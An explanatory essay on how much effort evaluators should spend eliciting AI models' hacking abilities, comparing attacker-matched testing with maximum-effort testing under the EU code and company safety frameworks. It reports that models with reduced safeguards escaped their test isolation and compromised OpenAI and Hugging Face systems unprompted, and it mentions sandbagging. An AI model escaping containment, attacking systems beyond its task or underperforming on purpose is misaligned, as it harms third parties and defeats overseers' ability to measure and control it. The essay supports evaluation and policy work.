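# How much effort to put into drawing out an AI model's hacking ability: matching the attacker or testing at the maximum

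## Why a hacking test result depends on the effort behind it

Companies that build large AI models test how well those models can break into computer systems, as do a few government institutes and specialist firms. The results affect whether a company releases a model, who gets to use it and what protections go around it. But the score always reflects the model together with the software the evaluators wrote around it, the computing they paid for, any extra training they gave it and the hours their specialists spent getting it to work. More of any of these can raise the score, sometimes by a lot. So evaluators have to decide how much to put in before they report what a model can do, and they disagree about how. Some would match the effort to what a particular kind of attacker could put in, while others would always push as hard as they can. There is also a case for publishing results at a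 range of spending levels and letting readers choose which to use.

### The tests and the people who use them

The simpler test format is the capture-the-flag task, which human hackers have long used for contests and training. Someone sets up a program or machine with a weakness, such as weak encryption or a flaw in a website, and hides a short string of text, the flag, where only a successful attacker could read it. The model gets a command line, some hacking tools and an instruction to find the flag. It issues commands one at a time, reading the output of each, until it submits the right string or uses up its budget. Marking needs no judgement because the string is either right or wrong.

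The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) grades its tasks from "technical non-expert" up to "expert". In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on the expert tasks for a model from the company Anthropic. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025. The 73% was measured under particular settings, as an average over five runs with a limit of 50 million tokens each. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, about four for every three words, and the limit on them in one attempt is called the token budget.

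A capture-the-flag task isolates one skill. Real intrusions combine dozens of steps across many machines, so evaluators build simulated networks called cyber ranges to test for that. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress at that limit. However, no defenders watched the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, so AISI drew no conclusion about whether it could attack a well-defended system.

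Since then the institute has built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency. The hardest has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Private evaluators also use several test formats of increasing difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, covers small, well-scoped challenges, full attack workflows, and a suite in which the model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 63% of the time on the easier challenges in that last suite, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge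 in the top "Elite" class.

Developers use these results most directly. Most large developers have published a safety policy with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" if it can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. After preliminary evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, the company could not rule out that level. Defenders use the results too. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the range result in December 2026, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience at once.

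### Four places to put effort

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting a model to show its full ability on a task. Elicitation effort is the money, computing, staff time and expertise they spend on that work. They can spend it in four ways, which differ a good deal in price and in who can afford them.

One part of that effort is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. A language model only produces text, so the scaffold runs the commands in that text and returns the output. It can be a bare loop around a command line or an elaborate system in which several copies of the model divide up the work and check each other. Long runs need something between the two, because a model can take in only so much text at once. For its longest tests, the British institute added a tool that compacts the earlier history so that the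 model can keep going. Building a scaffold takes engineering time, but mostly once, and reusing it takes little further work. Ordinary paid access to the model is enough to build one, without its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, acknowledges that elicitation methods have no standard form, which makes one developer's scores hard to compare with another's.

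The easiest way for evaluators to add effort is to buy more computing, which lets them run each attempt for longer or make more attempts. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10, and the most expensive at under $60. At the average price, a suite of 100 tasks with ten attempts at each would cost about $10,000, and the evaluators would have to pay again for every new model. But making too few attempts can hide an ability the model has. If a model's true success rate on a range is three in ten, as Mythos Preview's record on The Last Ones suggests, an evaluator who stops after three attempts has about a one-in-three chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34) of seeing no success, and might well report that the model can't do it.

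Fine-tuning is further training, here on hacking tasks or something close to them. It changes the model's weights, so it requires either the weights themselves or a training service that the developer chooses to offer. Most outside evaluators and most attackers therefore can't fine-tune a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, but a thief who steals the weights can, as can anyone using a model with published weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who has the weights can run and fine-tune the model with no further research investment. Fine-tuning still takes worked examples, computing power, and people who know how to train a model without damaging it. It can also remove a model's habit of refusing harmful requests, which would otherwise lower the test result because a refusal is scored as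 a failure. Developers can also avoid refusals by testing a version from before the safety training, or by switching safeguards off for the evaluator.

The last kind of effort is expert iteration, in which specialists read the transcripts of failed runs, work out what went wrong, fix it and run the test again. A tool may have timed out, or the model may have misread the answer format or dropped a good idea too early because its instructions told it to be brief. Expert iteration doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it takes skilled people's time, which may be scarcer than money in the weeks before a release. It is also the kind of effort most open to dispute. Repairing a broken tool removes an obstacle unrelated to hacking, but adding an instruction that steers the model toward the flaw in a particular task gives away part of the answer, so the score partly reflects the specialist's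 skill. Many real fixes fall somewhere between the two.

### Ceilings and lower bounds

A model reaches success rate *s*(*e*) when evaluators spend effort *e* on it. Its capability ceiling, *s*\*, is the success rate it would reach under the best elicitation. Since *s*(*e*) ≤ *s*\* for any *e*, a test gives only a lower bound on the ceiling. Under-elicitation means reporting less ability than the model has because evaluators put in too little effort, and its size is *s*\* − *s*(*e*). Evaluators can't observe this gap directly. They can only put in more effort and see whether the score rises, and even a flat score may just mean that they haven't thought of the right trick yet.

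A test result is not always a lower bound on a model's hacking ability. A few lucky runs can push the measured success rate above the true one. The model may also have seen a puzzle's published solution during training, in which case solving it is weak evidence that the model could solve a new one. The Frontier Model Forum lists this among the weaknesses of capture-the-flag tests. The bound also applies only to the task tested, so a high score on an undefended network isn't a lower bound on what the model could do against an alert security team.

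### The model alone, the attacker with the model, and uplift

A capture-the-flag or cyber range score measures what the model does alone once someone has given it a target. An attacker working with the model may achieve more or less than that. A skilled attacker may notice that the model is repeating failed steps and correct it, or supply a stolen password it could never have guessed. An unskilled one may ask the wrong questions or fail to understand a correct answer.

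Uplift is different again. It is the difference a model makes to what an attacker could already do without it:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success with everything else the attacker has)

"Everything else" includes search engines, existing hacking tools and older models. To measure uplift, researchers run a controlled trial in which one group gets the model and another doesn't. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes a version in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of an attack with and without the model. The attacker who gains the most from a model isn't necessarily the most dangerous. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 2% to 40% and a state hacking team's from 90% to 95%. The novice gains 38 points and the team only five, but the team is still much more dangerous.

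Two studies from RAND, an American research institute, show how much these quantities can differ. In the earlier one, people, some with a security background, had eight hours to attempt capture-the-flag tasks with the help of leading chatbots from August 2025. The chatbots gave no statistically significant uplift, and hardly anyone solved the harder tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, an off-the-shelf coding agent from Anthropic, running models from 2026. It solved each task in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. A human did little more than deal with hung processes.

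The second study used newer models as well as replacing the chatbot with an agent, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. It also had no new group of novices, so the uplift is inferred from what the model did nearly alone. That inference seems sound, given how little the human contributed. Still, anyone who had used the 2025 trial to judge what those tasks require of an AI model would have been badly out of date within a year.

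### Sizing up the attacker

If the effort behind a test should resemble an attacker's, somebody has to say what attackers have. An attacker tier is a class of attackers with similar money, skill, time and access. The usual starting point is a scale of five "operational capacity" levels from RAND (2024), in a study of how to stop people stealing model weights. Each level describes the resources behind a single operation, and each includes the capacities of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which come down to this:

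| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | Already in hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Opportunistic professional efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have less of everything except access |
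| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100, across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

RAND calls the levels thresholds along a continuum and warns that they squeeze funding, skill, staff and access into one number.

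The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, defines "non-state external threats" as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the specific operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. This definition matches OC3, except that the budget is in euros and insiders are excluded, since the code defines insider threats separately.

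Both definitions were written to decide how well a company should guard its weights, so they fit only loosely when used to decide how hard to push a model in a test. Neither covers tokens, machine learning skill, or whether the attacker holds the weights or only pays for access. A crime syndicate with ten excellent hackers may have nobody who can fine-tune a model, which a lone graduate student may do in an afternoon. The budgets are also an odd guide to test effort, since at the $10 average for a 50-million-token run, an OC1 amateur's $1,000 would buy about a hundred runs, more than the evaluators in these examples made on any one task.

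Another problem with setting a budget for a single operation is that attackers can reuse what they develop. RAND notes that for well-equipped state attackers, one more attack costs far less than developing the means to carry it out, because they use the same means many times. The same applies to any attacker with a good scaffold. Once the scaffold exists, its cost is spread over every later target, and if someone posts it online, the next attacker can use it for free.

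### Two ways to be wrong

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. The figures are hypothetical, though they follow experiments in which larger token budgets raised success rates. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens would probably conclude that the model occasionally gets lucky, whereas the result at 50 million could put the same model over a capability threshold.

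The two percentages don't show how much repeating the short attempts would help. Fifty million tokens would also cover 25 separate attempts of 2 million each. If every short attempt had an independent 5% chance on the same task, at least one of the 25 would succeed about 72% of the time (1 − 0.95^25), well above the success rate of the single long run. But a 5% average could equally mean that the model always solves one task in twenty and never solves the other nineteen, in which case repeating the short attempts would gain nothing. A reader can't tell from the 5% figure alone which case applies, and the difference matters greatly for an attacker with a few hundred dollars.

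Evaluators who put in too little effort risk missing a danger. If they do, the developer releases the model without the safeguards its own policy would have required, and defenders put off work they should have started. The opposite mistake is a false alarm, where the score reflects help that no attacker under consideration could get, such as months of specialist attention or training that needs the weights of a closed model. Finding a flaw takes the same ability whether the person means to exploit it or patch it, so unwarranted restrictions on a model take a tool away from defenders. While the weights stay private, the developer can correct either mistake after release, though not without some loss. Once it has published them, it can still retract a false alarm, but it can't recall a model whose danger it missed.

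## What company policies and the EU code of practice ask for

The EU's code of practice and OpenAI's safety policy each have a clause on elicitation, so evaluators at the large developers don't decide how hard to push a model entirely by themselves. Both clauses call for matching the attacker and also for something close to maximum effort. They combine these standards differently, and neither gives a figure for tokens or attempts.

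### The EU code: attackers set the minimum

The code is voluntary and was drafted by independent experts. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those that don't have to show compliance some other way. The European Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The American developer xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the testing rules. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list. The testing rules cover only the most advanced models. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

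In Appendix 3.2 of the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, signatories promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Their techniques must minimise the risk that the model is under-elicited or deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately doing worse on a test than it could). The code's examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and adjusting the model's rate limits, scaffold, tools and the computing power it gets while it works.

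The clause then adds two matches. Signatories will "at least" match the elicitation capabilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario. They will also match the way people are likely to use the model, which means giving it the same kind of scaffold and tools as the products planned for it, or as known products built on similar models. Put as an inequality, the effort *e* behind a test has to satisfy

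*e* ≥ max(*e*_art, *e*_attacker, *e*_use)

where *e*_art is what state-of-the-art elicitation takes, *e*_attacker is what the relevant attackers could supply, and *e*_use is what the model's ordinary users will have. Effort isn't really a single quantity, so the inequality has to hold separately for scaffolds, computing, training and expert work. But it makes clear which requirement bites in a given case.

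If the expected attacker is an amateur with $1,000, *e*_attacker is small, but the company must still use state-of-the-art elicitation. If the attacker is a state agency with its own machine learning researchers and unpublished methods, *e*_attacker may be the largest of the three, and the company would have to go beyond what other evaluators do. And if customers will run the model inside an elaborate coding agent, testing it with a bare loop around a command line is inadequate whichever attacker the company expects. The company must at least match its attacker's effort, and it can't use a weak attacker to justify doing less than the other two require.

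Much still depends on who the attacker is, and companies decide that when they write their risk scenarios. The code also lets them decide how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them. A company that wrote only about novices would only have to match novices. But that would be hard to reconcile with the code's description of cyber risk, which covers both lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors and increasing the impact that attackers can achieve, which can include helping those who are already skilled.

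Some provisions of the code allow less effort. One recital calls for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. Another lets a company use less than the state of the art if a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule the risk out. This exception seems narrow for hacking ability, because a failure at low effort rules out very little unless the model fails by so wide a margin that nobody expects better elicitation to close it. The exception probably covers little besides small and old models.

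A wider exception lets a company skip independent outside evaluation if a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on light-weight benchmarks, give or take a negligible margin of error. But two models that score the same at one level of effort may still differ in their maximum ability. In an invented example, both might solve 20% of tasks at 2 million tokens, while at 50 million one stays at 20% and the other reaches 60%. The code partly addresses this problem by requiring companies to run the benchmarks under its evaluation rules and leave a wide safety margin for measurement error. Whether that is enough depends on how much effort companies put into the benchmark runs.

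### Four weeks and an adequate budget

"State of the art" describes testing methods better than amounts of effort. Appendix 3.4 of the code comes closer to specifying an amount, because it lists what companies must give the teams that run the tests. Its only number for effort is a minimum of 20 business days, which the code considers suitable for most risks and kinds of test. That time has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging them, running them and analysing the results.

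Twenty working days, or about four weeks, is comparable to the several weeks that a lone professional (OC2) spends on RAND's scale of attackers, and well short of a crime syndicate's several months (OC3). The comparison also depends on team size. Ten evaluators working for 20 days put in 200 person-days, while ten criminals working for three months, at about 20 working days a month, put in 600. The criminals have to spend much of that time choosing targets, breaking in and getting paid. If they spent a third of it getting the model to work well, they would match the evaluators' effort. A team of only three evaluators would be far behind.

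The code asks for "adequate" computing budgets that allow sufficiently long runs, several runs in parallel, and repeats. It also asks for adequate staffing and engineering support, partly so that engineers can inspect results and fix software bugs or refusals that artificially lower the score. This work is the least disputed part of expert iteration, and the code takes no position on the disputed practice of giving hints about a particular task.

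The team needs relevant expertise. A doctorate, three years of work in the field or having developed a widely used evaluation method would each qualify. The team also gets the version of the model with the fewest safety measures and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings. Independent evaluators are entitled to the same access, time and resources as the company's own staff. This could matter more than the 20 days to an outside firm that would otherwise have only ordinary paid access.

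All of this applies to the full assessment a company carries out before release. During development, the company also runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, and those don't have to meet the standards in the appendix.

A regulator could easily check the 20 days, but "adequate" computing is much harder to check. A company could plausibly call 2 million tokens per attempt adequate for a short puzzle, yet in AISI's illustration a model goes from 5% to 30% as the limit rises from 2 million to 50 million. The standard should still become stricter without being rewritten, because AISI now publishes results at limits of 50 and 100 million tokens, and a developer that stops at 2 million will have trouble describing its method as state of the art.

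### OpenAI: attackers decide which tools count

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says its tests try to estimate how much "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of a model. Evaluators use the most capable system settings, "the best presently-available scaffolds", and a version of the model that rarely refuses on safety grounds. They aim for the "high end of expected elicitation by threat actors", adjusted for the access those attackers would have. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, for example, evaluators should also fine-tune the model, as the company did in 2025 before it released the weights of gpt-oss.

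Under this approach, evaluators use only the kinds of effort available to the attacker, but push those as far as they can. If the attacker only rents access to a closed model, the evaluators use the best scaffold and may leave out fine-tuning. The EU code lists fine-tuning as an example technique and doesn't limit it to models whose weights are released. OpenAI has signed the code, so if it tests a closed model without fine-tuning, the model could pass under OpenAI's own policy, but OpenAI could still end up in a dispute with the Commission over whether the test was good enough.

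OpenAI offers the release of weights only as an example of when to fine-tune, so its evaluators could reasonably fine-tune the model to account for theft of the weights, or reasonably decide not to. The choice depends on whether the threat model, which OpenAI writes itself, includes a thief.

OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. It commits to watching for new techniques and reassessing its tests as needed. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers equipping models with tools, prompts and fine-tuning "to test the upper bound of the potential harm". This is compatible with OpenAI's position, since evaluators can aim for the maximum and still fall short of it.

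When a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI also asks its evaluators either to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or to use a conservative upper bound on how the model would have scored had it tried. An upper bound is much harder to establish than a lower bound. Running the test and recording the result is enough for a lower bound, but an upper bound requires an argument about everything the evaluators didn't see, and OpenAI doesn't explain how to make that argument.

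The order in which OpenAI runs its tests also fits poorly with its lower-bound principle. Every covered model first goes through automated evaluations, each with a score fixed in advance that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. More expensive work, such as attacks by human experts or long studies by outside firms, follows only if the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, asks for it. If a model scores below these marks, the group may conclude that it is below the threshold and recommend no further testing. Weak elicitation in the automated stage can therefore both produce a score that is too low and prevent the expert work that would have revealed the error. The group can still ask for more evidence, and how often it does so for models that scored well below these marks would be a good indication of how seriously OpenAI takes the principle.

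OpenAI has dealt with some of this uncertainty by treating models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet the EU code and a Californian law, describes this practice and repeats the lower-bound principle. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, after further tests, it announced that it believed the model had reached that level.

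The April 2025 framework may not last much longer. In May, when OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework, it called the April 2025 framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But by August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it was promising to "evolve" that framework to reflect the abilities of future models and the environments they operate in. Two weeks later, it was still applying the Critical threshold in almost the original words.

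### Which attacker each threshold names

Evaluators can match an attacker only if someone has specified which one. Capability thresholds are an obvious place to specify it, and the Forum has collected six member companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026.

| Company and level | Attacker named | What the model would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, e.g. with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking | Give material help, beyond public research and tools, in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
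| Anthropic | None | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | None | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | None | Take over a well-protected corporate network automatically, from start to finish |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | None | Find and reliably exploit critical unknown flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them |
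| Meta, Cyber 3 | None | Cause widespread economic damage through fraud and scams at scale |
| Microsoft, Medium | Low-skilled | Partly automate separate tasks in low-level attacks |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Give meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled, or well-resourced and expert | Help the low-skilled attacker find and exploit major flaws, or enable the expert to use novel strategies against hardened targets |
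| OpenAI, High | None | Remove bottlenecks to scaling attacks, e.g. by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | None | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |

Only Amazon and Microsoft specify an attacker, and they do so mostly by skill, which is a poor guide to budget. Amazon's moderately skilled attacker could be a student with $200 or one with a stolen cloud account, and evaluators trying to match that attacker's effort would have to choose between them. Amazon does give a baseline, "other publicly available research or tools", so its threshold requires measuring the model's uplift over that baseline, not only the model's own score.

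Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI instead describe what the model can achieve, without specifying an attacker to match. The natural test is then whether the model can do it at all under the best elicitation the evaluators can arrange. OpenAI's wording for the Critical level also affects which kinds of effort are fair, because the model may have tools but must find and exploit the flaws "without human intervention". Correcting the model halfway through an attack counts as intervention, but spending weeks improving the scaffold beforehand arguably doesn't.

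Google DeepMind's threshold refers to expected harm, and that suggests adding up over all kinds of attackers. One way to do it would be

additional expected harm = Σ *n*ᵢ × Δ*p*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ

where, for each attacker tier *i*, *n* is the number of attempted attacks, Δ*p* is the uplift in the chance of success, and *h* is the damage from one success. Take 10,000 attempts by novices that each gain one percentage point and do $100,000 of damage when they succeed. They add $10 million. Five attempts by state teams that each gain five points, with $1 billion at stake, add $250 million. These figures are made up, and with more novices or a larger gain for each of them the order could easily reverse. But a test matched to a single tier would give only one term of the sum. The Forum treats a version of this as an open question, namely how to compare a small benefit to a great many novices with a large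 benefit to one capable attacker.

Evaluators need two different tests for Microsoft's Critical level, because a model reaches it by meeting either half of the definition. For the low-skilled attacker, a clear failure under very strong elicitation is reassuring, since a beginner is unlikely to do better than the specialists who ran the test. A success under the same conditions doesn't show whether a beginner could have done the same. For the expert, even a failure by the model alone is only weak evidence of safety, because an expert brings skills the model lacks and may need help with only one difficult step. Evaluators would have to give the model to real experts with enough time and money to count as well-resourced.

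That half of Microsoft's threshold is unusual. According to the Forum, frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled and well-resourced groups might use a model, even though these groups may be able to do the most harm. It suggests that such groups may get less immediate value from the tools and may pay more attention to international norms. The argument about value is reasonable but limited. The argument about norms looks weak, because the Forum also recommends that companies study the 2017 NotPetya attack as a worst case, and several Western governments attribute that attack to Russian military intelligence.

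Some of the wording has since become more specific about attackers, or at least scenarios. The second tier in OpenAI's governance framework largely repeats the High threshold but specifies uplift to "small organizations", which would include a syndicate of ten but not a state agency. OpenAI therefore now has two versions of nearly the same threshold, and only one specifies whose resources an evaluator should consider. Meta's revised policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, defines its thresholds for weaponization by how much uplift a model gives towards carrying out a threat scenario.

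Beyond the Forum's six, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine companies' policies and lists full elicitation of a model's capabilities as an element they tend to share. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that two developers, xAI and Magic, rely on quantitative benchmarks much more than most. A policy that fixed the score but left the token limit, the number of attempts and the scaffold open would let the company change the result by changing the effort, even though a numerical threshold looks stricter than a phrase like "meaningful uplift".

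### What developers do, and what they disclose

OpenAI has followed its policy on removing refusals, and this led to security breaches. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal hacking tests, models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards "to allow for full testing of cyber risks", which its framework and the EU code both call for.

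High-effort testing has become more expensive than the price of tokens suggests. After the incident, OpenAI required stronger isolation for work that runs model-written code, and monitoring for every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, a test suite that used to cost $10,000 in computing would cost about $12,000, plus the cost of the engineers who build the isolated environment.

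Disclosure is patchier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about elicitation for their 2025 models with what Appendix 3.2 of the code requires. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, credits Anthropic with reporting flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also notes that Anthropic reported some results in other fields as "pass@5", the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds. The number of attempts affects how to read a score, because a model with a 5% chance per attempt has a pass@5 of about 23% if attempts are independent (1 − 0.95^5). "Flexible" is less informative, because a reader can't tell whether the model had 2 million tokens or 50 million.

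The institute's summary of the code mistakenly omits the words "at least" from the requirement that companies use methods that "match" the capabilities of misuse actors. Without those words, the minimum reads like a target, and a company could think it had done enough once it reached its attacker's level.

A year later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level and described in detail what the model had done. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write working attacks for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, the company built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, "using far fewer output tokens", and used two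 flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI also states that Astra ran these benchmarks with the permissions of Daybreak Blue, the company's programme for defensive security work, and not those of an ordinary customer. But the text of the announcement omits any token limit, the number of attempts, a description of the scaffold, whether anyone fine-tuned the model for the tests, and how long the experts worked with it. It was a short notice ahead of release, and OpenAI left further details of its testing for the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model.

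The omissions matter little for the Critical rating itself, since a lower bound already over the threshold is enough. They matter more for working out which attackers could repeat the result, because an amateur could manage a browser attack that took one run and $50 of tokens but not one that took three specialists a month. AISI's report on Mythos Preview gives the number of attempts (10) and the token limit for each (100 million), so a reader can begin to make that estimate.

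## The case for matching effort to each kind of attacker

Tier-matched testing matches elicitation effort to what a named tier of attacker could supply, and reports the result as a claim about that tier. The argument for it is that a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous when particular people can use it against particular targets, and those people differ enormously in money, time and skill. If three specialists spend a month guiding a model through a simulated intrusion, evaluators learn something about attackers who employ specialists, but very little about a novice who can pay for access to the model. Some companies also name an attacker in their capability thresholds. If a threshold is written for low-skilled attackers, a success that took expert help can't settle whether the model has crossed it.

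### Results that someone can act on

In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) recommend that evaluators first find out who will use a test's result and what decision it will inform. Evaluators should then describe the threat, pick the ability that would make the critical difference to the attacker, and set the level at which it becomes dangerous. In their example, an official is deciding whether to allow a model's deployment and worries about software developers who work inside critical infrastructure but have no security training. These insiders can already program and already know the network, so evaluators needn't test general coding or outside reconnaissance. They should test the skill the insiders lack, which is moving from machine to machine unnoticed. The threshold is whether the model can write code that does this and that standard security products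 would probably miss. Evaluators would need a different test for a gang with no foothold in the network.

The right safeguards also depend on the attacker. Refusals, account monitoring and identity checks hinder a novice who rents access to a model, but they do little against a state agency that has stolen the weights. The useful protection against that agency is security around the weights. A developer that learns only that its model can take over a corporate network doesn't know which of these safeguards to strengthen, or whether restricting the model to vetted customers would help.

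Defensive advice has the same problem. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes an assumption it calls "attacker scarcity," which is that expert attackers are few, so a software company with 50 employees can expect them to go after richer targets. A new model hardly changes that company's position if only state teams can get dangerous results from it. But if amateurs can get them for, say, $50, the company has to prepare for intrusions it used to be too small to attract. Irregular thinks scarcity is already weakening, which makes it more useful to know how far an ability has spread to less capable attackers.

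Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a capability score covers only part of the risk, because harm also depends on how often attackers would use the ability and how much damage they could do with it. Attackers adopt a tool when it cuts their costs, lets them hit more targets at once, needs little expertise or helps them evade defences. They give phishing as an example. From late 2022, chatbots could write fluent phishing emails, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Another group's count fell sharply that year after a provider of free web domains closed. They suggest that writing the emails was probably never what limited phishing, though they admit the data can't prove it.

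They also wrote 100 requests for help with common attack techniques, phrased as a real attacker might phrase them. Three leading models of the time complied with at least 90% of these and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because the help only sped up known techniques and users needed technical knowledge to benefit. That rating is now out of date, because building an agent took great skill then, whereas by April 2026 RAND's researchers could use a ready-made one. But the paper had recommended tracking the skill barrier, so its method would have caught the change.

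Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) add cost estimates to this argument in Google DeepMind's attack-chain framework, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They point out that a defender can't tell what to buy from a high score on a reverse-engineering puzzle. They examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, chose seven typical kinds of attack, and looked for bottlenecks, the phases expensive enough to limit who can attack. Ten security experts at Google then estimated what a median colleague would need to repeat 13 major historical attacks without AI. With labour priced at $500,000 a year, weaponization (preparing the malicious code) averaged about $207,000, or 36% of the cost of an attack, compared with about $45,000 for reconnaissance.

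An amateur on RAND's lowest level has at most $1,000, so weaponization would have to become about 200 times cheaper before the amateur could afford it. A syndicate with $1 million can already pay. A model that halves the price would save the syndicate about $103,000 to spend on its next victim, but the amateur still couldn't afford weaponization. Google salaries are probably higher than what criminals pay, but not 200 times higher.

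The framework therefore recommends measuring how much a model reduces the time, expertise and cost of getting past each bottleneck, and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. In the first trial, Gemini 2.0 Flash was allowed 30 commands per challenge and solved 11 of 50 (22%). That overall score doesn't show how much its results varied by skill. It did best at staying hidden (40%) and worst at exploiting flaws (about 6%), so it would have helped an attacker already inside a network more than one still trying to get in.

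### A reason to stop

Evaluators also need a reason to stop adding effort. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. Each tenfold increase in computing improved performance by roughly the same amount, and the institute saw no plateau. Performance must stop rising eventually, since a range has a finite number of steps, but evaluators who try to test at the maximum currently have no sign that they have reached it. In practice, they stop when their own money or time runs out. An attacker's budget is a less arbitrary place to stop, because results that require more than that budget show what a richer attacker could do.

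### Turning an attacker into a test specification

Evaluators first need a fuller description of the attacker than "low-skilled". Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, uses six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels, and those for money range from under $1,000 to over $10 million. Zhang rates AI skill separately from hacking knowledge, which RAND's scale does not do. Zhang also notes that under many company policies, evaluators can't tell whether five attempts or a hundred would be realistic. They can work this out by converting each of the attacker's resources into test settings.

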